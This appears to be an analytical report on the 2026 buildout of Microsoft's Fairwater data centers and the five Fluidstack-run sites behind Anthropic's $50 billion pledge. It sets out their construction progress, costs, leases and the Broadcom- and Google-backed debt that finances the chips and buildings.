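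Even if Microsoft can eventually get that much power in Mount Pleasant, it probably needs Atlanta to save time. Grid connections, buildings and chips arrive in stages, and a company that can combine sites doesn't have to wait for one of them to be finished. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave another reason to build in stages. Each generation of chips needs different power and cooling, and he didn't want to be stuck with a single specification. Microsoft's network also connects to its older supercomputers, which can take on some of the work.

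Microsoft's linked sites do not yet have more power than Amazon has on one campus. Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta and the first Wisconsin building together have about 1,005 MW of critical IT load. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives 1,037 MW for Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty, since about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A gigawatt on one campus was therefore possible by late 2026, so the case for linking distant sites depends on Microsoft's larger plans.

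### What Microsoft had built by late 2026

Epoch AI dates the opening of the first Wisconsin building to 16 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) said startup work took place in April and announced on 23 June that the building was fully operational. The Atlanta site had doubled in size that same month, when a second pair of buildings opened.

| | Atlanta | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| First opened | October 2025 | April 2026 |
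| Critical IT load in the latest estimate | 636 MW | 369 MW |
| Equivalent in Nvidia H100 GPUs | 769,000 | 446,000 |
| Estimated cost, including chips | $24.1 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Projected critical IT load | 636 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that even half of the Atlanta site had enough compute in December 2025 for 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

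At the June opening, Microsoft president Brad Smith said Wisconsin now had the world's most powerful supercomputer. Atlanta had considerably more capacity by then, according to Epoch AI. Smith could still be right if he was comparing single clusters, because Atlanta's total comes from two pairs of buildings with a little over 300 MW each.

Microsoft's cost figures for Wisconsin are much lower than Epoch AI's. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* reported a cost of $3.3 billion and 337.6 MW of power in September 2025. Like Amazon's $11 billion figure for Indiana, the $3.3 billion probably excludes the cost of most of the chips. At Epoch AI's usual $12 billion per gigawatt, a site of that size would cost about $4 billion without computers.

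The next stage in Wisconsin may come later than Epoch AI expects. In July 2026, Epoch AI projected that a second building would open in February 2027, based partly on a March 2025 statement from Microsoft. But in June 2026, Microsoft gave 2028 as the date for its second facility. Microsoft and Epoch AI may be counting buildings differently, but if they mean the same one, Epoch AI's date is about a year too early. Epoch AI's total of 2,263 MW also depends on nine more buildings, and workers were still leveling the ground for those in May 2026. Permission is less of an obstacle, since the village board had approved up to 15 data centers, as Lehr (2026) reported in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*.

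People living near the Wisconsin site heard a hum when the equipment started up. Microsoft's *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026) says that, according to its monitoring and several neighbors, measures taken by mid-June fully resolved the problem. But Cawley (2026), in *The 'world's most powerful AI data center' hit with massive class-action lawsuit*, reported in July that some residents were suing Microsoft over noise, light and dust.

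### Who uses the sites

Microsoft said from the start that Fairwater would serve OpenAI, its own AI research team and its Copilot assistants, but did not say how much capacity each would get. SemiAnalysis says the Wisconsin site is fully dedicated to OpenAI and the Atlanta site is also for OpenAI, while Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of each. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it uses Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, among others, to train its most advanced models.

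There still appears to be no public account of a training run that used both sites. OpenAI's description of its network covers the connections within a supercomputer, where GPUs work in lockstep, and doesn't mention a job divided between Atlanta and Wisconsin. Microsoft said in November 2025 that jobs that used to take months would take weeks on linked sites, but it hasn't published results that would let anyone check this. Companies rarely disclose how they train their best models, so a run across both sites could have happened without outsiders knowing.

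The link between the two sites can be useful even without splitting each training step between them. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. One site could generate the attempts while the other trains on them. The sites would need to exchange only text and, occasionally, a new copy of the model, which is far easier than averaging changes to the model every few seconds. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft aimed to combine the sites for large training jobs, but he also expected to use them for generating data and for inference.

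Microsoft pays for its data centers differently from Anthropic, which leases buildings and chips that other companies finance with debt. Microsoft's capital expenditure was more than $34 billion in one quarter of 2025, over two thirds of Anthropic's $50 billion pledge. *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026) put the company's revenue for the year to June 2026 above $331 billion. Microsoft does rent the Atlanta buildings, which the developer QTS built for it, but it owns the chips inside them.

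## The buildings behind the pledge: five sites and their progress

Epoch AI linked five sites to Anthropic's pledge, with a combined 1,428 MW of critical IT load. Each is smaller than the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Bitcoin miners are developing three of the sites, and Fluidstack has a stake in the other two.

| Site | Place | Developer | Critical IT load | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
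| Lake Mariner | Barker, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | First building open since July; last one due by the end of March 2027 |
| Barber Lake | Colorado City, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | First halls due by the end of December, the rest by the end of March 2027 |
| Abernathy | Abernathy, Texas | Joint venture led by Fluidstack | 168 MW | Due in the second half of 2026; no public report of an opening |
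| River Bend | St. Francisville, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | Launch ceremony in October; computing due from the second quarter of 2027 |
| Meridian Arc | Not stated by Epoch AI | Joint venture of Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | No opening date from Epoch AI |

At each site, a project company owns the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, and Anthropic leases the capacity from Fluidstack. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) reported that Anthropic would separately get Google's TPU chips from Broadcom and put them in TeraWulf's and Cipher's data centers, where Fluidstack would run them. Epoch AI also estimates that the New York buildings hold TPUs.

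### Leases from before the announcement

Fluidstack's deals from before the announcement account for 714 MW of the 1,428 MW, or half. Its leases of August and September 2025 cover 378 MW at Lake Mariner and, as Cipher Mining (2025) announced, 168 MW at Barber Lake. On 28 October it formed a joint venture with TeraWulf for another 168 MW at Abernathy. Fluidstack then added 39 MW at Barber Lake on 20 November, eight days after Anthropic's announcement.

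None of the three developers' deals named the final user. Cipher said only that Fluidstack built clusters for some of the world's largest companies. Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack, described the Abernathy user in *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025) as a "global hyperscale AI platform developing frontier-scale foundation models". That description fits Anthropic, but it also fits Google, which was backing Fluidstack's leases at the time.

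The sizes of the buildings suggest that Fluidstack was already working to a standard design. Lake Mariner's two large buildings, the first phase at Barber Lake and the Abernathy campus all have 168 MW of critical IT load, despite having different owners. Fluidstack may have had one customer in mind for all of them, or it may have leased the capacity expecting to find buyers.

If Anthropic was already the customer that autumn, its announcement made public deals that others had signed on its behalf. If it wasn't, Anthropic took over capacity that another AI company would probably have used. Either way, about half of the construction and the jobs that came with it would most likely have gone ahead without the announcement. Anthropic's promise to pay for the capacity could still have been new.

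### Lake Mariner, from coal plant to TPUs

Lake Mariner lies next to the Somerset power station, New York's last coal-fired plant, which closed in 2020. The heavy transmission lines that carry electricity out of a large power station can also bring it in for a bitcoin mine or data center. TeraWulf began with bitcoin mining. The company says that at the end of September 2025 it had 245 MW of capacity running on the campus for mining and 22.5 MW for AI and similar work.

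By then, TeraWulf had leased 450 MW to Fluidstack and 72.5 MW to Core42, a cloud company from Abu Dhabi. The total was about twice what the campus was running, so TeraWulf had to draw more power from the grid, switch off mining machines, or do both.

The 450 MW in TeraWulf's announcement is total power, and the 378 MW in Epoch AI's table is the critical IT load of the same buildings. The total is about 1.2 times the IT load. At Barber Lake in West Texas, the maximum power is 1.45 times the IT load in the original lease. Climate probably explains part of the difference, because a site needs enough power to cool its chips on the hottest day of the year, and summers are much cooler at TeraWulf's site on Lake Ontario.

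Fluidstack's part of the campus consists of three buildings:

| Building | Critical IT load | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB3 | 42 MW | Open, with rent due since 13 July |
| CB4 | 168 MW | Chips installed and powered in two of four halls; the whole building due by the end of December |
| CB5 | 168 MW | Due by the end of March 2027 |

The dates and the figures for the two larger buildings come from *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). Subtracting those two figures from the 378 MW leaves 42 MW for CB3. TeraWulf often gives a figure of 102 MW. In AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 TeraWulf Inc Earnings Call*, for example, TeraWulf's managers say that CB3 brought the campus to 102 MW of rent-earning capacity. That number covers all tenants, so the other 60 MW or so must belong to Core42.

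CB3 opened about 13 months after crews began clearing the land. The building has only a ninth of the capacity that Fluidstack leased.

Fluidstack starts paying rent for each building when TeraWulf delivers it. Fluidstack can extend the ten-year lease twice, by five years each time. If CB3's term started on 13 July 2026, it will end in July 2036 without an extension and in July 2046 with both. TeraWulf expects about $700 million a year from all its tenants on the campus once CB5 is open. Its leases with Fluidstack and Core42 average about $780 million a year, so the rent probably rises over time.

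TeraWulf had promised to deliver the buildings in phases through 2026. It delivered CB3 on time and had a reasonable chance of doing the same with CB4, where half the halls already had power in November. CB5, which accounts for 44% of the leased capacity, will be up to three months late if TeraWulf keeps to its new schedule. That is a modest delay for a project that started from cleared ground in 2025.

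Patrick Fleury, TeraWulf's chief financial officer, estimated the cost at $8.9 million per megawatt of critical IT load, within the original range of $8 million to $10 million. By the end of September the company had spent about $2.9 billion and had about $1 billion left to spend. These figures again seem to include Core42's buildings, because the total of $3.9 billion would cover about 438 MW at $8.9 million per megawatt.

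Anthropic said in its IPO filing that its first facility of this kind became operational in 2026. This is probably CB3, which has the earliest confirmed start at any of the five sites. Barber Lake and River Bend had not opened by early November. Abernathy is also possible, since its developers planned to open it in the second half of the year.

### Barber Lake and the price of signing early

Cipher Digital, formerly Cipher Mining, missed the September 2026 date it had promised for the first 168 MW in Texas. Cipher Mining (2025) gave January 2027 for the additional 39 MW. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Q3 2026* (2026) reported on 2 November that the first halls would arrive in the fourth quarter and the last in the first quarter of 2027, so parts of the first phase could be up to six months late.

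Cipher collected its first rent from an AI data center in the third quarter. The rent came from its Black Pearl campus, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026), so it does not show that Barber Lake had opened.

The tenant's repeated design changes probably contributed to the delay. They cost about $409 million, or $2 million per megawatt of critical IT load, according to 金融界's account of Cipher's earnings call, *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Labor and materials also became more expensive. Tyler Page, Cipher's chief executive, said the company and its tenants had at first been willing to sign leases before the design was settled because they wanted to move quickly. Cipher now tries to complete 30% to 60% of the design before signing.

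These changes help explain what Anthropic meant by saying the data centers would be "custom built" for its workloads. Fluidstack had leased Barber Lake seven weeks before the announcement, and at least some of the customizing happened after that, while Cipher was already building. Changing the design during construction was expensive, though waiting for a finished design might have taken longer.

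Cipher's tenant reimburses about $50 million of the cost of the design changes, and Cipher pays the other $359 million. In return, the lease now lasts 20 years instead of ten and brings in about $9.1 billion instead of $3.8 billion. The average annual rent rises from about $1.85 million to $2.2 million per megawatt. Part of that increase pays for the higher construction costs, and part may only reflect rent that rises each year, since a longer lease includes more of the later years.

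Cipher's finance chief, Greg Mumford, said Barber Lake's annual income would have fallen to about 13% of its construction cost without the new terms. The new terms restored it to about 15%, even though Cipher's cost rose to about $13 million per megawatt. That is $4.1 million, or nearly 50%, more per megawatt than at Lake Mariner. Cipher's share of the design changes accounts for only $1.7 million of the difference, so Barber Lake would have been the more expensive site even without them. TeraWulf's low cost at Lake Mariner may also be hard to repeat, as it expects to pay $10 million to $12 million per megawatt at its next campus.

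Page thought the most valuable result was a direct relationship with a leading AI lab, presumably Anthropic, for which Cipher hopes to develop more data centers. The new lease gives the tenant a building that suits its computers but commits it to ten more years of rent on a site where no hall had yet opened.

### Abernathy and TeraWulf's exit

TeraWulf and Fluidstack set up the Abernathy venture to build a data center with a 25-year contract worth about $9.5 billion. *TeraWulf inks $9.5B extension to Fluidstack deal* (Harper, 2025) reported that TeraWulf would hold a majority stake and that the partners expected to deliver the building in the second half of 2026. They could also add later phases on the same campus, which already had transmission lines and some other infrastructure.

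On 6 July 2026, before the building was due, TeraWulf announced that it would sell its entire 50.1% share to investors led by Fluidstack (TeraWulf, 2026). It had invested about $450 million, and the sale price was $530 million, in three installments up to April 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Surges on $19B Anthropic AI Lease, $450M Fluidstack JV Exit*. If the buyers pay every installment, TeraWulf will have gained about 18% in less than nine months.

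TeraWulf said it preferred to invest in campuses that it owned outright and where it dealt directly with the customer. This was believable because it announced the same day that it had just leased a site in Kentucky to Anthropic without Fluidstack in between. The sale would also simplify TeraWulf's accounts.

A developer might also sell because it expects problems. That is less likely here because the lead buyer, Fluidstack, was TeraWulf's partner, knew the project well, and still paid more than TeraWulf had invested. But Fluidstack needed Abernathy for its largest customer and may have been willing to pay extra for control, so the price is weak evidence of whether construction was on schedule.

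The sale also made Abernathy's progress harder to track. TeraWulf is publicly traded, so it reports on its projects every quarter, while Fluidstack is private and does not have to. There appears to be no public report since July on whether the data center has opened.

### River Bend and Meridian Arc

River Bend is one of the further sites that Anthropic had promised. The bitcoin miner Hut 8 is developing the campus in St. Francisville, a rural town outside Baton Rouge, and it will draw 330 MW to supply 245 MW of computers. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) wrote in the October newsletter *AI* that Hut 8 had launched the campus the week before. Louisiana's governor attended the launch, as did Anthropic's head of compute, James Bradbury, and some 300 bankers, investors and utility officials.

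Fluidstack will lease and operate River Bend, and Anthropic will supply the TPUs. Computing should start in the second quarter of 2027 if there are no delays. CB3 at Lake Mariner took 13 months, so Hut 8 had presumably been building River Bend for some time before the ceremony. Hut 8 eventually wants to expand River Bend to a gigawatt.

Meridian Arc is the largest and most obscure of the five sites. Its 430 MW make up 30% of the total, and the other four sites add up to just under 1 GW. Epoch AI lists Meridian Arc's developers and debt but no location or schedule, so any estimate of how much of the project will be ready by a certain date has a large gap.

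### How much came online in 2026

It would be unfair to count River Bend and Meridian Arc against Anthropic's promise that sites would come online throughout 2026, because the company hadn't named Louisiana, where River Bend is located, and Meridian Arc's schedule is unknown. The other three sites, Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy, have a combined 753 MW of critical IT load.

By early November, developers had confirmed that 42 MW of this was open, or about 6%. Two halls in CB4, with roughly 84 MW, had chips installed and powered but had not started commercial operation. If TeraWulf finishes CB4 on time, at least 210 MW will be open by the end of the year, 28% of the total. If Abernathy also opened as planned and Cipher delivers nearly all of Barber Lake in December, the share could approach 78%. A share near 78% is unlikely, because Cipher expects to be delivering halls into 2027.

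Read literally, the promise mostly failed in the first half of the year, when none of the three sites had a confirmed opening. At least one site came online in the second half, which is all the vague wording strictly required of any particular month. Anyone who read the announcement as promising finished data centers in 2026 would be disappointed, but the developers' schedules never supported that reading for Barber Lake, where the last 39 MW were always due in 2027.

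A delay of a few months can be very expensive for Anthropic. Parekh cites estimates that opening River Bend one month early could bring in at least $1.3 billion in extra revenue, while leasing the chips from a cloud provider would cost about $200 million. At the same rate, a month's delay to a 168 MW building such as CB5 would cost Anthropic about $900 million in revenue. The landlord would lose only about $26 million in rent at the prices in these leases, plus any penalties.

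The $1.3 billion revenue estimate is probably too high for a typical site because it assumes every chip runs inference for paying customers. Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on inference in 2026. But even a quarter of that revenue would be many times the rent. This helps explain why Fluidstack signed leases for unfinished designs in 2025, and why the tenant at Barber Lake later accepted a higher rent to get the building it wanted.

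### Fluidstack as builder and operator

Anthropic said it was building the data centers with Fluidstack, but other companies are building most of them. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are responsible for 830 MW. Fluidstack is a developer only at Abernathy and Meridian Arc, which have 598 MW. At all five sites, Fluidstack takes over from the landlord. A landlord like Cipher delivers a building with power and cooling, and the tenant then fits out the interior. Fluidstack installs the computers and keeps them running for Anthropic.

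Fluidstack wants to do more of the construction itself. ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026) describes a plan to build data centers from factory-made modules, with robots welding and painting the parts. Fluidstack hopes this will cut construction to about six months, less than half the time CB3 took. It is also writing software that automatically assigns computers to AI models and warns operators when something goes wrong. Much of this information comes from job advertisements, and it doesn't show that any of Anthropic's five sites contains factory-built modules.

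In July 2026 news emerged that Fluidstack had raised $830 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Situational Awareness, an AI fund backed by the founders of the payments company Stripe, led the round. The valuation is puzzling because The Next Web had reported that Fluidstack was in talks at $18 billion that year. Investors may have agreed on the lower price well before the round became public, or the talks may have ended without a deal.

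The $830 million round is more than 12 times Fluidstack's 2024 revenue, but it would cover less than seven months of rent once all the buildings at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy are open. Those leases will then cost an average of about $1.5 billion a year, and the rest of the rent has to come mainly from Anthropic's payments.

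## How $50 billion of debt was raised against Anthropic's future payments

Anthropic will pay for the five sites over many years, but buying the chips and constructing the buildings took money up front. Banks, insurers and investment funds lent most of that money because they expected payments under long leases to repay it. Epoch AI traced $34.5 billion in loans for Google's TPU chips and about $15.2 billion for the data centers.

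Few of these lenders relied on Anthropic alone. Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design its TPUs, backs most of the chip loans, and Google backs the rent on the buildings. Both companies benefit when more TPUs go into use.

### The lease on the chips

The borrower for the chips is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one transaction, which holds the asset and the debt raised against it. The money moves in five steps:

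1. Atlas SP Partners, which belongs to the investment firm Apollo, puts $800 million of equity into the SPV and becomes its owner.
2. Lenders commit $34.5 billion. They pay it out in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, and expect to have paid about $24 billion by summer 2027.
3. The SPV buys racks of TPUs with a capacity of more than 1 GW.
4. Anthropic leases the racks for five years.
5. The SPV uses Anthropic's lease payments to pay interest and repay the lenders.

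The SPV owns the racks, so Anthropic's other creditors couldn't seize them if Anthropic went bankrupt. Paying in stages also protects the lenders, because the amount they have lent never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could sell. The arrangement benefits Anthropic because the borrowing sits on the SPV's books, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* explains. Anthropic still owes the lease payments, however it classifies them in its accounts.

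If Anthropic's payments had to repay the whole $34.5 billion in five equal yearly amounts, at an average interest rate of 6%, the company would pay about $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly all of its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025, but only about a sixth of the $47 billion run rate it had passed by May 2026. The real payments may be lower, because the lenders are also counting on the chips having some value when the lease ends.

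### Three tranches

The SPV divided its debt into three tranches, or slices, each with its own interest rate and place in the order of repayment.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Senior | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Senior | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Junior, after A1 and A2 | No |

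Once the lenders have paid out the full amount, annual interest will be $1.38 billion on A2 and about $383 million on B, for a total of nearly $1.8 billion. Interest on the B tranche will be more than a quarter of the interest on A2, even though B is less than a fifth the size.

Banks bought A1. Athene, an insurer owned by Apollo, was among the buyers of A2, according to *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, 董's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Insurers like this kind of debt because its steady payments help cover the pensions they owe, but they generally want it to be safe. Both senior tranches received private credit ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range.

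Anthropic couldn't have got such a rating on its own. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026) said in October that the rating agency KBRA had rated the company BB+, one step below investment grade, after looking at selected company data. Broadcom's ratings are about three steps above that line. Its promise let lenders treat $30 billion of Anthropic's lease payments almost as Broadcom's own obligation.

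The gap between the interest rates on A2 and B is 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. The A2 lenders accept the lower rate because Broadcom covers their losses and because they are repaid before the B lenders. Even without Broadcom's backstop, lenders who were repaid first would have accepted less than 8.5%. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as an upper limit on what the backstop is worth to the A2 lenders.

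That limit is based on an 8.5% rate for lending to Anthropic without support, but investors lent only $4.5 billion at that rate. If the SPV had tried to borrow all $34.5 billion without support, investors might have demanded a much higher rate or refused to lend. The backstop's main effect was probably to increase the amount of financing Anthropic could get.

The B lenders may also earn more than 8.5%. According to Bloomberg, they paid full price, but 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that they paid 98 to 99 cents for each dollar of debt. If they paid 98 cents, held the debt for five years and were repaid in full at the end, they would earn about 9% a year.

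Before the deal closed, Semafor reported expected rates of 4.75–5% on the debt with Broadcom's support and 8.75–9% on the rest. A2 had Broadcom's support but ended up with a rate above the 4.75–5% range. Its lenders apparently saw some difference between a loan to Broadcom and a loan to Anthropic that Broadcom had promised to repay if Anthropic didn't.

### Borrowing for the five sites

The loans for the buildings work similarly. The project company at each site borrows the money for construction and repays its lenders from the rent Fluidstack pays, which comes mainly from Anthropic's payments.

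| Site | Critical IT load | Project debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.200 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.300 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.250 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.700 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | 1,428 MW | $15.183 billion | $10.6 million |

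River Bend and Meridian Arc borrowed over 50% more per megawatt than the other three. Construction had become more expensive, as Cipher found at Barber Lake, and lenders may also have become willing to cover a larger share of the cost. The table doesn't show which mattered more.

Meridian Arc is probably in Indiana. Smalera (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1* that the leased chips were going to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, and none of the other four sites is in Indiana.

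Developers have very different amounts of their own money at risk. At TeraWulf's estimate of $8.9 million per megawatt, Fluidstack's buildings at Lake Mariner cost about $3.4 billion, and the debt covers roughly 95% of that. Barber Lake now costs about $13 million per megawatt, or $2.7 billion in total. The debt covers less than two thirds of that, so Cipher needs almost $1 billion from other sources.

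The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest, or $248 million a year. Fluidstack's rent averages about $670 million a year, 2.7 times the interest, but it also has to cover the principal and the cost of running the site.

The Lake Mariner lenders get 7.75%, two points more than the A2 lenders accepted, even though Google stands behind the rent and its parent Alphabet has a better credit rating than Broadcom. One explanation is that the A2 lenders pay for racks as they arrive, while the Lake Mariner lenders paid for buildings that didn't exist yet. Google's backstop for each building only takes effect when that building's lease begins. Until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has promised to fund the rest of the construction. Epoch AI also points to the conditions and limits on Google's support. Google's guarantee of $3.2 billion equals the debt but is less than half of the $6.7 billion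 that Fluidstack owes in rent over ten years.

### What would happen if Anthropic stopped paying

If Anthropic missed its lease payments on the chips for long enough, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the racks to be sold. The sale money would go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, then to the B lenders, and finally to Atlas SP as owner. If the sale didn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom would pay them the difference.

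Suppose the default came when the SPV still owed $24 billion to the senior lenders and $4.5 billion to the junior ones. Leaving out legal costs and unpaid interest, the losses would depend on the price of the racks:

| Racks sell for | Atlas SP loses | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29 billion | $0.3 billion | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $26 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
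| $15 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $9 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $19 billion | nothing |

The A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if Broadcom couldn't pay or its obligation reached the limit. Cape Fear Advisors found that limit, $29 billion, in Broadcom's June quarterly report. The limit is $1 billion less than the senior debt, perhaps because Anthropic will have repaid some of the money before the lenders pay out the last of it. Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays.

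Nobody knows what used TPUs would sell for. Airlines and their lenders have decades of prices for second-hand aircraft, and Huxiu's *博通暴跌20%，市场在怕什么？* (2026) notes that AI chips have no comparable market. TPUs may be harder to sell than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have software that runs well on them. In a shortage like the one in 2026, Broadcom could probably take over the lease and find another user. But Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is when chip prices would also be low. The bottom rows of the table are therefore more realistic than they would be if default and chip prices were unrelated.

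Losses on the buildings would fall in a different order. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would lose money first, because it would still owe rent to the project companies. It has nowhere near enough money to keep paying that rent for long. What happens next depends on whether the building is finished.

At Lake Mariner, once a lease has started, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the project's debt. If Google took over the lease, TeraWulf and its lenders would be in much the same position as before, but with a stronger tenant. If it paid to end the lease, the lenders would be paid first and TeraWulf might be left with an empty building. TeraWulf would lose its own investment before any shortfall reached the lenders, but that gives them little protection when loans have paid for 95% of the construction.

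If Fluidstack failed before a building was ready, the lenders couldn't call on Google. TeraWulf would have to finish a data center without a tenant, and the lenders' security would be a construction site with a good power connection. This risk applies to CB5, the last of the three buildings, until TeraWulf delivers it.

Google owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, sells it cloud services and chips, and received rights to TeraWulf shares in return for its guarantee. If Anthropic failed, all of these would lose value just as Google had to start paying rent. But Google is the company best able to use a data center full of TPUs, so it might lose less on the buildings than another guarantor would.

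### Why this need not be the $50 billion Anthropic announced

The two debts add up to $49.7 billion, which is close to Anthropic's $50 billion investment, but the two sums measure different things. Epoch AI may still have found most of the same project.

The chips and buildings cost more than $50 billion in total, because the SPV has $800 million of equity on top of its debt and Cipher has to put almost $1 billion into Barber Lake beyond its loan. The other developers' contributions would add to that total.

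Anthropic's payments will be even larger, because they have to cover interest and the landlords' profits. On the calculation above, five years of chip leases would cost about $41 billion. Ten years' rent on 1,428 MW, at the TeraWulf leases' rate of $1.9 million per megawatt a year, would add $27 billion. The total would be about $68 billion, excluding Fluidstack's charge for running the computers.

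It also isn't certain that the chips are part of the $50 billion pledge. Apollo (2026) said the loan would support Anthropic's "previously announced capacity expansion of more than 1GW", starting in mid-2026. This could refer to Anthropic's October 2025 deal with Google, which promised well over a gigawatt of TPUs in 2026. Anthropic announced that deal three weeks before its $50 billion investment and never said whether the two overlapped. If the pledge didn't include those chips, it is a coincidence that the debt also comes to $50 billion.

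### Will lenders keep up with AI companies?

Epoch AI concluded from these loans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power, at least if established companies are willing to bear part of the risk. AI companies need far more money than they make in profit, so a shortage could in principle slow that growth. But investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its run-rate revenue was less than $9 billion.

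Epoch AI's argument relies partly on timing. It says that much of the money came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so lenders were betting on growth they hadn't seen yet. That doesn't fit the chip loans, which make up 69% of the total. According to Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026), the parties were still negotiating on 8 May, and the terms could change. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had already passed $30 billion by April. When the lenders closed the deal in June, Anthropic was several times as large as when it announced the investment, and it had just raised $65 billion from shareholders.

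The building loans are better evidence of early confidence, but much of that confidence was in Google. Semafor thought that without Google, TeraWulf and Cipher would have had to borrow at the rates charged to very risky companies, if they could borrow at all.

Later events have further supported Epoch AI's conclusion. The June deal was the first on what Broadcom (2026) calls the AI XPV Platform, a plan with Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone to finance more than 20 GW for leading AI companies. In August, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported talks about a second deal. SiliconANGLE said it could include $60 billion to $70 billion in senior debt and about $30 billion in junior debt.

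In a smaller deal that followed on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for Broadcom chips and network equipment, which a new SPV will buy and lease to Anthropic. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report, says deliveries should begin in 2027. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 GW.

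Senior debt with Broadcom's support makes up about $43.5 billion of the October loan, or 69%, compared with 87% in June. The remaining $19.5 billion ranks behind the senior debt and is over four times the size of June's B tranche. Blackstone will provide the part of this that lenders have already committed. Some investors were evidently willing to take far more risk on Anthropic and its chips than they had been five months earlier. Reuters didn't report the interest rate, so it's unclear whether they had become more confident or were simply getting paid more.

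TeraWulf's 20-year lease with Anthropic in Kentucky, signed in July, appears to have a guarantor too. According to Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf's filing says "an investment-grade credit" should support the payments, but doesn't name the company.

### Suppliers that guarantee their own customers

Lenders' willingness to finance Anthropic still depends heavily on Broadcom and Google, and both have a reason to offer generous guarantees. The June deal lets the SPV use the lenders' money to pay for the chips as they arrive. Without it, Broadcom might have had to wait for a large part of a $35 billion order. The order looks like any other sale unless Anthropic defaults, perhaps two years later, in which case Broadcom may have to pay the lenders much of that amount.

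In The Information, Campbell and Pau called this a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand for its chips. They pointed out that Nvidia had used similar methods, but that Broadcom has less money to fall back on. Semafor made a comparison with Ambac and MBIA, two insurers that had guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When losses mounted and the insurers lost their top ratings, every bond they had guaranteed lost its rating too.

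The comparison shows the risk of one guarantor backing many deals that can fail together. But Broadcom's position is much safer than theirs, because it has a large business apart from its guarantees and its $29 billion limit on the June deal is small next to its market value of about $2 trillion.

Meta set a less risky precedent when it gave lenders a similar promise about the value of its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, in a deal that Morgan Stanley also arranged. Investors then priced those bonds much like Meta's own. Meta was guaranteeing a building for its own use and could judge its own plans, whereas Broadcom's risk depends on how another company performs. Broadcom said in an April filing that Anthropic's use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

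The larger worry is that more deals like these will follow. Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*, which relays The Information's reporting, estimated that financing 20 GW this way could involve $700 billion in chip purchases. In August, Bank of America analyst Tom Curcuruto calculated that Broadcom's guarantees could reach $370 billion by mid-2029. The senior debt in the first two deals comes to $73.5 billion when fully paid out, more than Broadcom's own debt, which Huxiu put at $64.9 billion. However, Anthropic will have repaid part of the first loan before the second reaches its peak.

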